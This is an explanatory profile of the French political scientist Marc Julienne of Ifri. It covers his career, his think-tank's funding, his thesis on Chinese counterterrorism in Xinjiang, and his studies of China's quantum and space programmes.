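# Marc Julienne: career, research and public views of a French China specialist

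## Who is Marc Julienne, and how did they come to direct Asia research at Ifri?

Marc Julienne is a French political scientist who works on China's foreign and security policy. Since early 2024, Julienne has directed the Center for Asian Studies at the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), a Paris think tank that Thierry de Montbrial founded in 1979 and still chairs. Julienne also teaches at the National Institute of Oriental Languages and Civilizations in Paris (Inalco), where they defended a doctoral thesis on Chinese counterterrorism in 2021.

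According to the staff biography, Ifri's *Marc Julienne*, Julienne joined in 2020 as head of China research, the title that appears in older articles. The present job covers a region that runs from India to the Pacific islands.

Julienne became director in the first months of 2024, but Ifri gives no exact start date. Françoise Nicolas was director until February 2024, according to Ifri's *Françoise Nicolas*, and Julienne's biography on Ifri's website carried the new title by about May. Nicolas was therefore almost certainly Julienne's immediate predecessor, though an interim director could have served in the weeks between.

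Françoise Nicolas joined Ifri in 1990 and was already running the center in December 2014, according to the Moroccan think tank Policy Center for the New South's *Françoise NICOLAS, Directeur du Centre d'Asie, Ifri* (2014). Nicolas is an economist who earned a doctorate in Geneva and works on East Asian trade integration and foreign investment. Julienne, who took over from Nicolas, specializes in security. Nicolas remains at the center as senior advisor.

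Julienne still held the post in late 2026. In *Stage au Centre Asie à partir de janvier 2027 (6 mois)*, a notice for an internship starting in January 2027, Ifri tells applicants to write to Julienne, whom it calls "directeur du Centre Asie".

### The posts before Ifri

Inalco's notice about the doctoral thesis award, *Marc Julienne, winner of the Irondelle 2021 thesis prize* (2022), gives the most exact dates for Julienne's early career. Ifri's biography adds the later posts.

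| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | Researcher | Asia Centre, Paris |
| 2015 | Visiting fellow | Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), Berlin |
| 2015–2019 | Research fellow | Foundation for Strategic Research (FRS), Paris |
| 2016–2019 | Associate doctoral student, with a defence ministry grant | Strategic research institute of the École militaire (IRSEM), Paris |
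| 2017 | Visiting fellow | Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences |
| 2020 to early 2024 | Head of China research | Ifri |
| 2023 | Visiting fellow | Institute for National Defense and Security Research (INDSR), Taipei |
| Since early 2024 | Director, Center for Asian Studies | Ifri |

Julienne worked for four years at FRS, a think tank on defence and security. For most of that time, Julienne was also a doctoral student with a grant from the French defence ministry's Directorate General for International Relations and Strategy, which handles the ministry's strategic thinking and its dealings with foreign partners. According to Inalco, Julienne was an associate of IRSEM, the ministry's research arm, because the ministry was funding the doctorate. Between 2016 and 2019, Julienne was therefore attached to both FRS and IRSEM while writing a university thesis.

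Julienne was in Shanghai in the middle of this period. Julienne was also in Berlin during the year of joining FRS, but the dates are given only in years, so it is unclear which came first. Julienne held the Taipei fellowship while heading China research at Ifri.

Julienne's three hosts abroad were different kinds of institution. MERICS is a German institute for the study of China that a private foundation, Stiftung Mercator, set up. The Shanghai academy is a Chinese state institution, and INDSR is a defence think tank that Taiwan's government supports. Julienne has therefore been a guest of official or semi-official researchers on both sides of the Taiwan Strait, which is useful experience for someone who writes about the conflict between them. His visits are little evidence of how freely people in either place spoke to a French visitor.

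Julienne defended the thesis on 27 May 2021, after the ministry's grant had run out and after the move to Ifri. Julienne had about six years of think-tank experience but had not yet finished the doctorate when Ifri put them in charge of its China research.

Julienne's stated research interests changed at Ifri. Ifri's older biography, from Julienne's time as head of China research, listed counterterrorism, naval strategy and "China in the space and quantum competition". The current list omits counterterrorism and naval strategy. It also no longer names quantum technology, although Julienne published a study of it in October 2024. Taiwan now has its own heading, China's relations with Russia appear for the first time, and the entry on space covers Taiwan's programme as well as China's. The older biography does not mention the Taipei fellowship, so the stay there and the growth of the Taiwan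 work date from roughly the same period.

### Two Asia centres in Paris

Asia Centre, where Julienne worked in 2013 and 2014, is separate from Ifri's Center for Asian Studies, despite the similar names. The spelling "Asia Center" refers to Asia Centre in Ifri's English biography of him, but to Ifri's own centre in Inalco's notice. Ifri's team is called the *Centre Asie* in French.

François Godement, a historian by training and a long-time professor at Inalco, founded both of the Asia centers where Julienne has worked. He created the one inside Ifri and worked there from 1985 to 2005, according to Institut Delors' *Francois Godement*. In 2005 he left to found Asia Centre as an independent body. Institut Montaigne's *François Godement* gives the same account. Ifri kept its own Asia team after he left. Julienne worked at Asia Centre and then at FRS before joining Ifri.

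Asia Centre is a membership association. On 24 June 2025, its members elected Arnaud Leveau president (Asia Centre, 2025). He replaced Jean-François Di Meglio, who had led the association for more than fifteen years and so was in charge when Julienne worked there. One of Leveau's declared priorities is to diversify the association's income and make it more secure, which suggests that money is a concern. The press release does not identify the association's funders.

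### What the center does, and what its director does

Ifri's *Center for Asian Studies* describes the center's two lines of research: how Asia's major powers deal with the rest of the world, and what is happening inside Asian economies and societies. The center focuses mostly on China, Japan, India, Taiwan and the Indo-Pacific, with less attention to Southeast Asia, the Korean peninsula and the Pacific islands. The Indo-Pacific is the strategic label for the Indian and Pacific Oceans taken together, and Ifri calls it "above all a political construct".

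At the end of 2025, Ifri's permanent Asia team had only four members, according to the institute's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026): Julienne, Sylvia Malinbaum (India and South Asia), Céline Pajon (Japan and the Indo-Pacific) and John Seaman. The team also draws on advisers and associate researchers, including Nicolas, Christian Lechervy (Pacific islands), and the associate fellows Juliette Loesch, Isabelle Saint-Mézard and Adrien Simorre. Julienne is the only permanent researcher whose listed field is chiefly China, and so combines running the team with doing much of its China work.

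The center publishes papers in its electronic series, *Asie.Visions*, and in Ifri's general series of studies, memos and editorials. It also holds closed round tables, expert seminars and public conferences. In 2025 these included a conference on India's attempt to reduce its economic dependence on China and a seminar on relations between Taiwan, the United States and China under Donald Trump. On 14 October 2026 the center held a morning conference in English, *Navigating Uncertainty*, on how Asian powers are adapting to the rivalry between the United States and China.

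Ifri publishes no job description for its center directors, but Julienne's recorded activity indicates that a good part of the work is still research. One version of Ifri's biography, *Marc Julienne*, lists ten publications dated between September 2024 and February 2026. Several have little to do with China's domestic politics, the subject of much of Julienne's earlier work. One is about a French frigate's voyage through the Indo-Pacific, another is about whether the G7 should admit South Korea, and the latest, written with Peter Chu, maps the people and institutions in the United States that shape policy on Taiwan. Some are collective works, including a January 2025 survey by the center's whole team of Asia's relations with the second Trump administration, and a June 2025 report with 22 national chapters from a network of European think tanks.

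Julienne's job also involves research trips. He visited both China and Taiwan before Marc Hecker, Ifri's executive director, interviewed him for the institute's podcast in autumn 2025 (*Chine Sud global et Occident*). Julienne also recruits the center's interns, who collect data, help organise events and edit publications.

On 17 September 2025, Julienne and Malinbaum spoke at a lunch for companies that fund Ifri, on relations between Europe, India and China since Trump's return to office. Société Générale, a French bank and one of Ifri's largest donors, hosts these lunches. In January 2025, Julienne had joined other center heads at a conference for business leaders on the geopolitical risks of the coming year.

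Julienne's post does not include running the institute. At the end of 2025, Julienne was not on Ifri's executive, strategic or operational committee, though the heads of the energy, Russia and security centers all sat on the strategic committee.

### Teaching at Inalco

Alongside the work at Ifri, Julienne teaches the international relations of Northeast Asia in Inalco's master's degree in international relations, according to Ifri and biographical notes from Atlantico (*Marc Julienne*) and ChinaFile (*Marc Julienne*, updated in May 2025). Northeast Asia usually means China, Taiwan, Japan and the two Koreas, so the course is broader than Julienne's own research and close to the core of what the center covers.

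Inalco is a public institution that teaches the languages of Asia, Africa, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, along with the history and politics of those regions. Julienne is at least the third head of Ifri's Asia team to combine that job with teaching at Inalco, after Godement, who taught there for many years, and Nicolas, who still does.

### Who pays, and how much that matters

Two sources of money need a reader's attention, the defence ministry's grant for the doctorate and Ifri's donors.

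The grant shows that the ministry thought research on Chinese security policy was worth funding, but not that it had a say in the findings. Julienne did the research at Inalco's institute for East Asian studies, under Jean-François Huchet, and Inalco awarded the degree. A sceptic could still point out that a defence ministry has more use for some questions than for others, and that a student with a desk in its research institute will often hear its concerns. This is a reason to examine closely how the thesis framed its subject, but it is not evidence of bias.

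Ifri's current funding comes from many sources. Ifri reports that private contributions supplied more than 70% of its resources in 2025, and the French state adds a subsidy. An undated Ifri page puts the private share at 83% of an €8 million income. In 2026 the institute counted more than 90 partner companies and organisations.

The donor list for 2025 includes arms and aerospace manufacturers (Airbus, MBDA, Naval Group, Safran, Thales), banks, energy companies and Google. It also includes a surprising number of public bodies, among them the Banque de France, the space agency CNES, the atomic energy commission and the SGDSN, the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security. So the French state supports Ifri through these bodies as well as through its subsidy, and the percentage does not fully separate private from public money.

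Some of these donors have a direct interest in Julienne's subjects. CNES, ArianeGroup and Eutelsat all work in the space sector, and Julienne writes about the Chinese and Taiwanese space programmes. Japanese donors include the country's development agency, its trade promotion agency, a state-owned bank and two big trading houses. No recognisably Chinese or Taiwanese company is on the list. Outside money can also go to a particular programme. For example, the Pacific Community, an intergovernmental organisation of Pacific states and territories, supported the center's research on Oceania when it began in 2022.

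None of this shows that a donor has shaped anything Julienne wrote. Donors do get access, through lunches, briefings and the chance to question researchers. The list names donors but not the amounts they gave, so it doesn't show how much losing any one of them would hurt Ifri.

Ifri says on its website that it relies on private donors to guarantee its "intellectual independence". But its founder, de Montbrial, writes in an essay on think tanks that being private does not in itself guarantee independence, and that internal governance and varied funding are what matter. He also writes in the foreword to Ifri's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) that the institute has no editorial line beyond competence and excellence, and that each researcher follows their own conscience.

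The governance de Montbrial has in mind rests partly on an ethics charter that the board adopted in December 2018. Under the charter, Ifri defends no particular interest or partisan cause, and the board must rule on any funding whose size or origin could cast doubt on the institute's independence. Ifri also has a three-member ethics committee, though one member, Dominique David, is an adviser to Ifri's president. These rules are sensible, but Ifri applies them to itself. Its range of guests is a modest point in its favour. In 2025 it received both China's ambassador to France and Taiwan's representative in Paris.

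The charter also requires anyone who speaks publicly in Ifri's name to use moderate language and make moderate judgments, a rule that bears on Julienne's press commentary. Work at Ifri is public in principle, but the charter allows some of it to stay confidential, so Julienne may have written more there than the published papers.

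## What did Julienne's thesis argue about Chinese counterterrorism?

Julienne's thesis, *Les stratégies chinoises de lutte contre le terrorisme* ("Chinese counter-terrorism strategies"), presents those strategies in its subtitle as a reflection of the rise of the security state (*État sécuritaire*). Julienne defended it at Inalco in May 2021, and it won the 2021 Bastien Irondelle prize, which the French association for war and strategy studies (AEGES) awards annually. Because the prize is for work on defence, war and strategy, it reflects the opinion of specialists in those subjects more than that of China scholars.

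The full thesis does not appear to be openly available online. Inalco's published summary gives the argument but not the sources or method, so it is unclear whether Julienne interviewed people in China or how much the thesis drew on the 2017 stay in Shanghai. Articles Julienne published before and just after the defence explain some of the reasoning.

In his thesis, Julienne studies how China fights terrorism to work out what kind of state it has become. He concludes that it is a security state, a regime that increasingly organises its rule around control and the prevention of threats. Policy clearly became much harsher after Xi Jinping took over the Communist Party in 2012, but it is harder to show that the nature of the regime explains the change, and other scholars explain it differently.

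### How violence became "terrorism"

Julienne first examines how Chinese academics thought about terrorism, how the law treated it and how leaders spoke about it. He analyses the leaders' speech as securitization, the security studies term for presenting an issue as a threat so that exceptional measures against it seem justified. Scholars developed the idea mainly with democracies in mind, where a government has to persuade the public before it can take such measures. China's leaders need public consent less, but they still have to mobilise officials, police and neighbourhood residents, and talk of a war on terror helps them do so.

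Most of the violence at issue took place in Xinjiang, a region in the far north-west that is home to the Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people. Chinese officials used to call it counter-revolution before they called it terrorism, according to Rodríguez-Merino in *Old Counter-Revolution, New Terrorism*. Lee, of the University of Kent, argues in a co-written article that securitization kept the leadership from seeing that its ethnic policy had failed, and that police crackdowns radicalised Uyghur nationalists.

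Chinese academics did not debate any of this freely. *How does the Chinese Communist Party legitimise its approach to terrorism?* (Zhang, 2018), a doctoral thesis at Leeds, examines the party's control over how scholars and elites discuss the subject. Chinese academic writing is therefore a poor independent check on the party's claims, though it is good evidence of what the party was willing to hear.

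In March 1997 China's legislature made it a crime to form, lead or join a terrorist organisation, according to a government white paper reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2024). Its standing committee passed a dedicated counterterrorism law almost nineteen years later, on 27 December 2015, by 158 votes to none with one abstention, according to NPC Observer's *Counterterrorism Law of the People's Republic of China*.

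While at MERICS, the Berlin institute, Julienne criticised the draft in a four-part series for The Diplomat, written with Johannes Buckow and Moritz Rudolf. In *How the Chinese Government Fights Terrorism* (2015), they called the draft's definition of terrorism "very vague" and open to abuse, because it covered speech as well as action and relied on broad ideas such as "social panic". The final definition, as China Justice Observer summarises it, is narrower in one way, because the act must serve a political or ideological purpose. But it then adds "or other purposes", which undoes most of that restriction, and speech can still qualify, so the criticism largely applies to the final version too.

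### What the authorities did in Xinjiang

The thesis follows policy in Xinjiang from the rising tensions of the 1990s to the recent campaigns against terrorism and extremism. In 1996 the authorities extended their "strike hard" campaigns, which had targeted ordinary crime since 1983, to separatism in the region. They also monitored Uyghur religious and social life more closely.

A series of attacks then increased the scale of the problem. Attackers drove a car into a crowd on Tiananmen Square in October 2013, stabbed travellers at Kunming railway station in March 2014, and struck a station and a market in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, that spring. In these three cities, 72 people died and 356 were injured in less than eight months, according to The Diplomat's *The Terrorist Threat in China* (2015), the first article in the MERICS series.

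The government had begun to centralise its response before most of these attacks. In August 2013 it created a top-level counterterrorism group under the minister of public security, and in January 2014 Xi took charge of a new National Security Commission. In May 2014 Xinjiang's party secretary called for a "people's war on terror", and another strike-hard campaign followed. The authorities asked the population, including Uyghurs, to report suspects. Julienne and the MERICS colleagues wrote in The Diplomat that by 2015 Xinjiang had at least 40,000 surveillance cameras in its streets, public places and mosques, and that the police were planning a system to track Uyghur activists and militants through big data. Some cities restricted fasting, long beards and headscarves.

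From 2017 the campaign went much further. *Counterterrorism or Cultural Genocide?* (2020), an essay in the *Made in China Journal*, lists mass internment outside the legal system, coercive "thought reform", limits on Uyghur births and the placement of children in state orphanages.

Julienne described the result in *Centenaire du PCC* (2021), a magazine article published within weeks of the defence. Julienne wrote that Beijing had used the fight against terrorism as cover to lock down Xinjiang physically with police and paramilitaries, digitally with surveillance technology, and culturally by destroying sites and repressing religious and traditional practices. The campaign against extremism, Julienne wrote, then added indiscriminate internment, birth control and forced labour. The article covers the party's whole record in a few pages and gives no separate evidence for these claims, so it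 is best read as a statement of Julienne's conclusions.

### Why the policy went abroad

Julienne argues that China's counterterrorism is now international, chiefly because China has more to protect abroad. Chinese companies and workers spread along the New Silk Roads, Beijing's programme of transport and trade links across Asia and beyond, and some became targets. *Terror overseas*, a policy brief from the European Council on Foreign Relations, counted 18 attacks that killed 40 Chinese nationals abroad in about a decade. In November 2015 the Islamic State group announced that it had executed a Chinese citizen for the first time. Days later, jihadists killed three employees of a Chinese state railway builder at a hotel in Mali.

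Julienne had already connected terrorism with China's dealings with its neighbours in a 2018 book chapter, cited by the Paris think tank IRIS (2019). The chapter's title describes the terrorist challenge as a national security issue and a determinant of regional policy.

Beijing also wanted to answer accusations of human rights abuses in Xinjiang. In 2019 it issued its first white paper on fighting terrorism, whose title linked counterterrorism to "human rights protection" in the region. A second, issued in January 2024, focused on legislation, according to Beijing Review's *China's White Paper on Law-based Counterterrorism Efforts* (2024).

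The thesis's most serious claim about Chinese policy abroad is that Beijing regards the entire Uyghur diaspora as a threat to national security and tries to neutralise it. Such a policy ignores differences among Uyghur migrants that appear in Julienne's earlier work. In The Diplomat's *Beyond Doubt* (2015), Julienne, Buckow and Rudolf traced how Central Asian governments had helped China by extraditing undocumented Uyghurs, which probably pushed migrants onto a new route through Southeast Asia. Some of these migrants wanted to join militant groups. Others wanted asylum, and many of them ended up in Turkey.

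### How Julienne's view changed

Julienne was writing about stability in Xinjiang by August 2013. His early articles on the subject mainly explained Chinese thinking to French readers. The October 2014 issue of *China Analysis* by Julienne, Wu and colleagues (2014) includes an article on the growth of terrorism in China that Julienne wrote alone. It relies heavily on Li Wei, who ran the counterterrorism centre at CICIR, a Beijing institute with close ties to China's intelligence service.

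Li offered an ideological explanation, arguing that attackers had once fought for ethnic separatism but now wanted a religious state and believed in martyrdom, which made them more violent and more willing to kill ordinary people. Li wanted China to move from "passive defence" to "active" and pre-emptive measures, but also warned against blaming terrorism on any one region, minority or religion. Official guidelines of September 2014 contained a similar warning. Julienne ended by asking whether such warnings were only pious hopes that would mask a general, repressive crackdown, which was a reasonable question given what followed in 2017.

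The Berlin articles are more critical of Beijing, but they still treat terrorism as a real problem. In The Diplomat, the three authors wrote that China faced a "genuine terrorism threat" that Western countries had been reluctant to talk about. They also described a vicious circle in which a government "obsessed with stability" answered unrest with repression and so alienated more Uyghurs. They thought scattered local groups had carried out most of the attacks, rather than the single organisation Beijing usually blamed.

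Their evidence was thin, as they admitted, because officials released little and few independent journalists worked in the region. For example, state media first reported two deaths in an incident at Luntai, in Xinjiang, in September 2014, then 50, and described 40 of the dead as rioters. Julienne's 2014 article gave that breakdown, but in 2015 the three authors wrote only that the attack killed 50, so readers would naturally take all the dead for victims. The 2014 article also puts the deaths at Kunming at eight, probably confusing them with the eight attackers. The total of 72 published in 2015 leaves about 33 deaths for Kunming.

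In July 2015 Julienne still thought that France and China could consider cooperating against terrorism, though they did not yet do so. Asia Centre's *La Chine et l'Europe face au terrorisme international* (2015) records his remarks at a meeting at the École militaire in Paris, where Li Wei also spoke. Julienne noted that China was still settling its definition of terrorism.

The tone was very different by 2021, when the thesis summary described a regime "obsessed with control" and on a "neo-totalitarian path". But Julienne had already made much of this diagnosis by 2015, including the obsession with control, the vague law and the repression that bred more unrest. Most of the change after 2015 was in Xinjiang itself, where mass internment had begun. Julienne also came to treat counterterrorism less as a bad response to a real danger and more as a cover for control.

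### The regime or the threat?

Beijing says it fights terrorism lawfully, as other countries do. In a text reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, the government says it protects human rights under its constitution and follows UN principles. China Daily's *V. Giving Top Priority to a Preventive Counterterrorism Approach*, a chapter of the 2019 white paper, cites the UN's global counterterrorism strategy as the model for removing the conditions in which terrorism spreads. Beijing and Julienne agree that the policy is preventive and that China has written a good deal of law for it. Julienne treats Beijing's defence of the policy as part of the policy itself, a message for foreign critics. His interpretation is plausible but doesn't refute that defence, which has to be checked against what happened in Xinjiang.

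On 31 August 2022, fifteen months after Julienne defended his thesis, the UN human rights office published an assessment that found serious human rights violations in the application of China's counterterrorism and counter-extremism policies. Michelle Bachelet, who then headed the office, said these could amount to crimes against humanity, as Tommaso Franco recalls in an op-ed. The finding contradicts Beijing's account and supports Julienne's description of the repression, but it does not establish why the Chinese government acted as it did.

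Sheena Chestnut Greitens, Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici instead argued in *International Security* in 2020 that China turned to mass repression in 2017 because its leaders had come to see the threat differently. Between 2014 and 2016, Uyghurs made contact with militant groups in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and the party began to fear that the wider population was open to infiltration. The Asan Forum's *Xinjiang and the Trans-nationalization of Uyghur Terrorism* also links the idea of a "transnational" threat to changes in how Beijing governed Xinjiang. Julienne's early articles contain some of the evidence for this view, including the arrest of eight Uyghurs in Indonesia and reports of hundreds more in Syria and Iraq. In *Rooting Out Resistance in Uyghur Society*, a thesis on Xinjiang policy from 1996 to 2017, Sciorati (2020) also questions how far regime type can explain state terror.

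Kam and Clarke take a view closer to Julienne's in *Securitization, surveillance and 'de-extremization' in Xinjiang* (2021). They stress that the party-state is trying to re-engineer Xinjiang society, and that it builds on Maoist practices such as the "mass line", the party's method of mobilising ordinary people.

Both explanations can be partly right, since a regime obsessed with stability will see more threats than another would. But the violence alone cannot explain the timing, because the worst attacks came in 2013 and 2014 and mass internment only in 2017. Fear of returning fighters could account for the delay, while one-party rule alone could not, as it was there all along. Julienne's argument can better account for the timing since it concerns a regime that was changing after 2012, but it still has to explain why the camps came in 2017 and not three years earlier.

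Comparing places is a better way to test whether fear of jihadists or the regime itself drove the policy. If it was fear of jihadists, harsh controls should fall mainly on people whom officials could link to militants. If it was the regime, similar controls should appear where there was no terrorism. In *Centenaire du PCC*, Julienne points to Hong Kong, where Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020, and calls the law an extension of the concept that Xi had applied on the mainland. This is good evidence that the party uses "security" against peaceful opposition. But Hong Kong had no mass internment, and like Xinjiang it lies at the edge of the country and has many people who resist Beijing's authority. A claim about the whole regime also needs evidence from ordinary provinces. For these, Julienne cites tighter party discipline, pressure on academics and the end of presidential term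 limits. These changes show growing control, but nothing close to what happened to the Uyghurs.

In 2019, *The New York Times* published a large leak of internal documents that may show what the leaders feared. The documents support both explanations. In speeches from 2014, Xi warned of Uyghur fighters with combat training in Syria and Afghanistan, and also called for the use of the "organs of dictatorship".

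If Beijing's policy rests on fear of attack, it should relax after years without one, whereas a security state would keep its controls. But keeping them would not settle the matter, because officials who believe in prevention will credit the controls with preventing attacks.

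## What do Julienne's studies say about China's quantum and space programmes?

While finishing the thesis on counterterrorism, Julienne began writing about Chinese technology for Ifri, first on space in January 2021 and on quantum science in February 2022. These studies follow on from the thesis because they raise the question of whether a state so concerned with control can also innovate.

### A bet on breakthroughs

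In *Le rêve quantique chinois* (2022) ("The Chinese quantum dream"), Julienne claims that Beijing relies more on technological breakthroughs that would shift the balance of power than on catching up with the US armed forces, which would take decades. His examples are artificial intelligence and quantum science, which uses the behaviour of single particles, such as photons, to compute, communicate and measure.

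The documents he cites show that quantum research ranks high among China's research priorities. In the government's 2016 plan for science and technology, the quantum computer comes second in a list of disruptive technologies, after the mobile internet and ahead of AI. Quantum control and quantum information also come second among 13 scientific questions of strategic importance. In an October 2020 speech on quantum technology to the party's Politburo, Xi Jinping praised China's capacity to innovate but admitted many shortcomings.

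None of this supports the other half of the claim, that Beijing puts less weight on conventional military power. Julienne reports that Xi, in his televised New Year address for 2018, celebrated progress on the quantum computer alongside China's first home-built aircraft carrier. China was pursuing both, and Julienne does not compare what it spent on each.

China's spending on quantum research is hard to trace. Julienne added up the amounts in the science ministry's reports on one special programme and got 1.35 billion renminbi, about €176 million, for 2016 to 2020. The 2017 amount was missing, so he estimated it from the number of projects that year and the average grant in other years. The total excludes the quantum satellite, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' own budget, universities, the army, provincial governments and companies. Some reports put state investment at $10 billion, but Julienne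 distrusts them because they give neither sources nor method.

He still concludes that China is probably among the world's biggest investors, judging by the number of programmes and the government's obvious interest. That is a reasonable guess, but the sum he could document is less than a fifth of what the French state promised in 2021 for its own five-year quantum plan.

Much of the work takes place at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei, about 400 km from Shanghai. Its quantum department had 55 senior researchers, more than half of whom had trained partly abroad, often in Germany or Austria. Its head, Pan Jianwei, earned his doctorate in Vienna under Anton Zeilinger, a leading specialist in entanglement, which links particles so that they share properties at a distance. Pan also owned 11% of QuantumCTek, a university spin-off that listed on the Shanghai stock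 exchange in 2020.

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have quantum researchers at their own technology university, but Julienne did not regard the PLA as a central actor. He suggested that money and talent were too scarce to spread widely, and he thought it likely that the army's university worked closely with Hefei. Defence companies also worked closely with Hefei. In 2017, for example, a state shipbuilder and USTC agreed to set up three joint laboratories, on quantum navigation, communication and detection. The PLA could therefore benefit more from the research than its modest part in it suggests.

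### What the networks and computers can do

In Julienne's view, China's clearest lead is in quantum communication, especially quantum key distribution (QKD). Two people who want to exchange secret messages first need a shared key. With QKD, they transmit the key using photons, then send the encrypted message over an ordinary channel. An eavesdropper cannot copy the photons, and any attempt to read them disturbs their quantum state, which alerts both parties. Much of today's encryption relies instead on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, which a powerful enough quantum computer could do.

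The QKD line between Beijing and Shanghai opened in September 2017. At more than 2,000 km, it was the longest in the world, and it already carried government, financial and defence information when Julienne wrote. Light fades in optical fibre, and only about 1% of photons survive 100 km, so the builders installed 32 relays, roughly one every 70 km, to regenerate the signal. Julienne points out that the line is therefore not quantum from end to end, and so not fully secure. Physics protects the key only between relays, because the key is readable inside each relay and its safety there depends on locks and trustworthy staff.

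China's quantum satellite, Mozi (also called Micius), had the same weakness at first. In 2017 it relayed the key for a video call between Beijing and Vienna, and so held the key. In 2020 Pan's team removed this weakness by having the satellite send entangled photons to two ground stations 1,120 km apart, so the satellite no longer held the key. But the key rate fell from about 1,000 bits per second to 0.1. Mozi covers a given area for about six minutes at a time, so at that rate it could deliver at most 36 bits per pass, and a standard 256-bit key would take at least eight passes.

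Julienne nevertheless expects a worldwide network to give China a considerable advantage. It would protect the country's embassies and armed forces, and foreign customers would come to depend on a Chinese state supplier. Other countries can instead use "post-quantum" encryption, new mathematical methods that run on ordinary computers and that quantum computers should not be able to break. Julienne describes these methods but does not weigh them against QKD. If they work, a Chinese QKD network will be worth less than he suggests. The US standards institute plans to help federal agencies and technology companies adopt post-quantum methods by 2035, according to The Wire China's *The Quantum Panic* (2025).

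He is more sceptical about quantum computers. An ordinary computer uses bits, each of which is either 0 or 1, while a quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of the two. A quantum computer achieves "quantum advantage" when it does a calculation that no ordinary computer could finish in a reasonable time. Pan's team announced this twice. In December 2020 it reported that a processor using photons had done in 200 seconds a calculation that would take a leading supercomputer 2.5 billion years. In mid-2021 it reported that a 66-qubit superconducting processor had finished in just over an hour a task that would take a supercomputer at least eight years.

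Julienne writes that many physicists think such comparisons mean little, because they ignore the high error rates of qubits and the tendency of entanglement to break down. Each machine had also demonstrated an advantage on only one calculation, which its makers had programmed it to perform and which had no scientific or practical use. He makes the same criticism of Google, which had announced quantum advantage first, in 2019. He thought working applications were probably still decades away.

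The full study exists only in French. *China's Quantum Dream* (2022), Ifri's English summary, says that China has made remarkable progress "in reaching" quantum advantage. This is a stronger claim than the one in the French summary, where China has only announced that it reached it.

### Can an authoritarian state make breakthroughs?

Julienne ends the study with two opposing hypotheses. The first is that an authoritarian state cannot make real technological leaps, because it attracts few foreign researchers and its own scientists work under surveillance and pressure, which leads them and their managers to keep a low profile and avoid projects that might fail. The second is that China will become a great scientific power almost automatically, because its research budgets and its numbers of scientists and patents are growing so fast.

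His own answer is closer to the second, with reservations. To him, the quantum results seem to show that China can progress rapidly and will no doubt make breakthroughs. But up to the time he wrote, its scientists had excelled more at innovative experiments than at fundamental discoveries, which still came mostly from Europe and North America. Mozi is a good example. In a 2020 magazine article that Julienne quotes, the French physicist Pierre Lemonde and a co-author wrote that the European Space Agency had turned down such a mission because it lacked scientific ambition, as laboratories on the ground had already demonstrated the physics. China funded one anyway and gained a technology with possible uses.

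Politics makes Julienne more cautious. In May 2021 Xi called for research institutions to have more autonomy, yet the party had been tightening ideological control of universities since 2017. Julienne thinks this climate is bad for innovation unless the party shelters a few strategic fields, as it did with nuclear physics and ballistic missiles under Mao. Quantum physics would very probably be one of them.

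The idea of shelter is plausible, but it makes his answer hard to test. Success in quantum physics would be equally consistent with the view that political control does little harm to science. Julienne does not attempt a fairer test, which would compare quantum research with a similarly funded field that had no protection. A third possibility, based on his figures on the Hefei researchers, is that China's progress owed a good deal to training in freer countries.

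### The advice to Europe, and what has happened since

Julienne returned to the subject in October 2024 with *China's Quest for a Quantum Leap*, a policy brief for ReConnect China, a research project that the European Commission funds. He made three recommendations:

- Europe should examine any partnership with China or investment there carefully, because quantum technology has military potential and the party and state dominate the industry.
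- It should keep up with applications and technical standards, so as not to depend entirely on foreign ones.
- It could help to prevent the United States and China from developing separate norms.

The first and third conflict somewhat, since Europe would have to keep its distance from Chinese laboratories while mediating on standards.

EU policy has moved towards the first recommendation. The EU effectively excludes Chinese organisations from some key areas of the 2026–27 funding round of Horizon, its main research programme, according to *Fragmented Europe* (2026), a report by the European think-tank network ETNC. ETNC also says France wants to strengthen European skills in quantum applications, as Julienne had urged. There is less sign of Europe acting as a go-between, and European governments do not yet agree on how to put their China policy into practice.

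The brief names two obstacles for China, weak private investment and isolation from foreign technology. Julienne was right that the sector depends on state funding but may have been wrong to see this as a weakness. Cheung (2026), in *Decade of Policy Support Drives Quantum Breakthroughs*, describes several layers of patient, state-aligned funding that let Chinese quantum companies put deployment ahead of quick profits. This suits a technology that may not earn much for years. ETNC reports that the government also created a fund of one trillion yuan (€127 billion) for emerging technologies in 2025. The fund covers quantum computing, biotechnology, robotics and other fields, so it is unclear how much quantum firms will get.

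The evidence on whether isolation has hurt Chinese quantum research is mixed. Researchers at MERICS found that fewer than 10% of the quantum papers published in EU countries in 2023 had Chinese co-authors, after growth in joint work between 2017 and 2020. China's share of the most-cited papers rose over the same period, so by that measure isolation had not yet hurt its research. But the scientists doing this research include many who trained in Europe before relations cooled, and the next generation may not have that chance.

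Later evidence supports Julienne's judgement that China is better at applying quantum physics than at discovering it. Cheung describes a decade in which policy moved from basic science towards engineering targets and deployment, and counts the Beijing–Shanghai network and Mozi as working infrastructure. Later evidence also supports Julienne's caution about quantum computers. Sam Howell of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Wire China that code-breaking was the most worrying of China's quantum ambitions, but in early 2025 there was no sign that China was close to it.

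### Three purposes in space

Julienne describes the space programme in similar terms, with a determined state catching up but still behind. In *China's Ambitions in Space* (2021), he writes that the programme serves national development, military power and competition with other great powers. The first two purposes date from the programme's beginnings, while the third has grown in recent decades.

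He also argues that the Chinese space agency is mainly a public face for international cooperation, while the state body for defence industry and the PLA, especially its Strategic Support Force, make the real decisions. Beijing dissolved that force in April 2024, but the military still has a role. Institut Montaigne's *China's Space Dream*, which describes the sector in early 2025, also finds military ambitions and state direction.

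Julienne told the trade publication SpaceNews in 2024 that the Moon programme serves the third purpose above all (Andrew Jones, *China seeks its own Apollo moment*). China aims to land astronauts before 2030. Julienne said that if they arrive before the Americans return, it would signal that China is at least as capable in space as the United States. Such a landing would bring prestige, but it would not close the wider gap he had described in 2021. In *Racing to the Moon* (2023), Julienne and Paul Wohrer warned against too close a comparison with the 1960s, because both countries now want a lasting scientific presence on the Moon.

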